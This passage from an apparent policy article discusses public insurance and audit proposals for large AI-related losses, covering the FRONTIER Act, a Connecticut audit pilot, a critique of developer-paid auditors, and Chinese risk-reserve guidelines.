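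Congress faces a similar trade-off over when to act. If it waits for good data, a disaster could come first, and insurers might withdraw as they did in 2001. If it acts now, it could set the fees far too low and find them hard to raise. Preparing the law and defining a disaster early, while leaving the size of the layers open, would reduce the risk of waiting without committing the government to a price.

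### Bills and official action

In the United States, the main federal proposal in this area deals with audits rather than compensation. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed independent organisations to check how they manage risk. Connecticut has passed a law allowing up to five such organisations to take part in a voluntary pilot from July 2027. Developers whose systems pass would have stronger evidence for their defence if they were sued.

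Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own auditors, as banks did with the agencies that rated their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. He says Congress could amend the FRONTIER Act to use insurers instead, since they lose money when they misjudge a risk. CSIS replies that auditors would need a public licence, and that the state bills bar auditors' staff from owning shares in the companies they check. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the audit model, funded the CSIS report. Neither audits nor checks by insurers would cover losses larger than insurers and developers could pay.

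China has moved further towards public support for insurance. CSIS describes guidelines from March 2026 that call for a national risk-reserve system to support specialised cover in priority technologies, starting with pilot zones around Beijing, the Yangtze River Delta and the Greater Bay Area. The guidelines mainly aim to speed up the use of new technology, and more cover could do that even if the largest losses remained uninsured.
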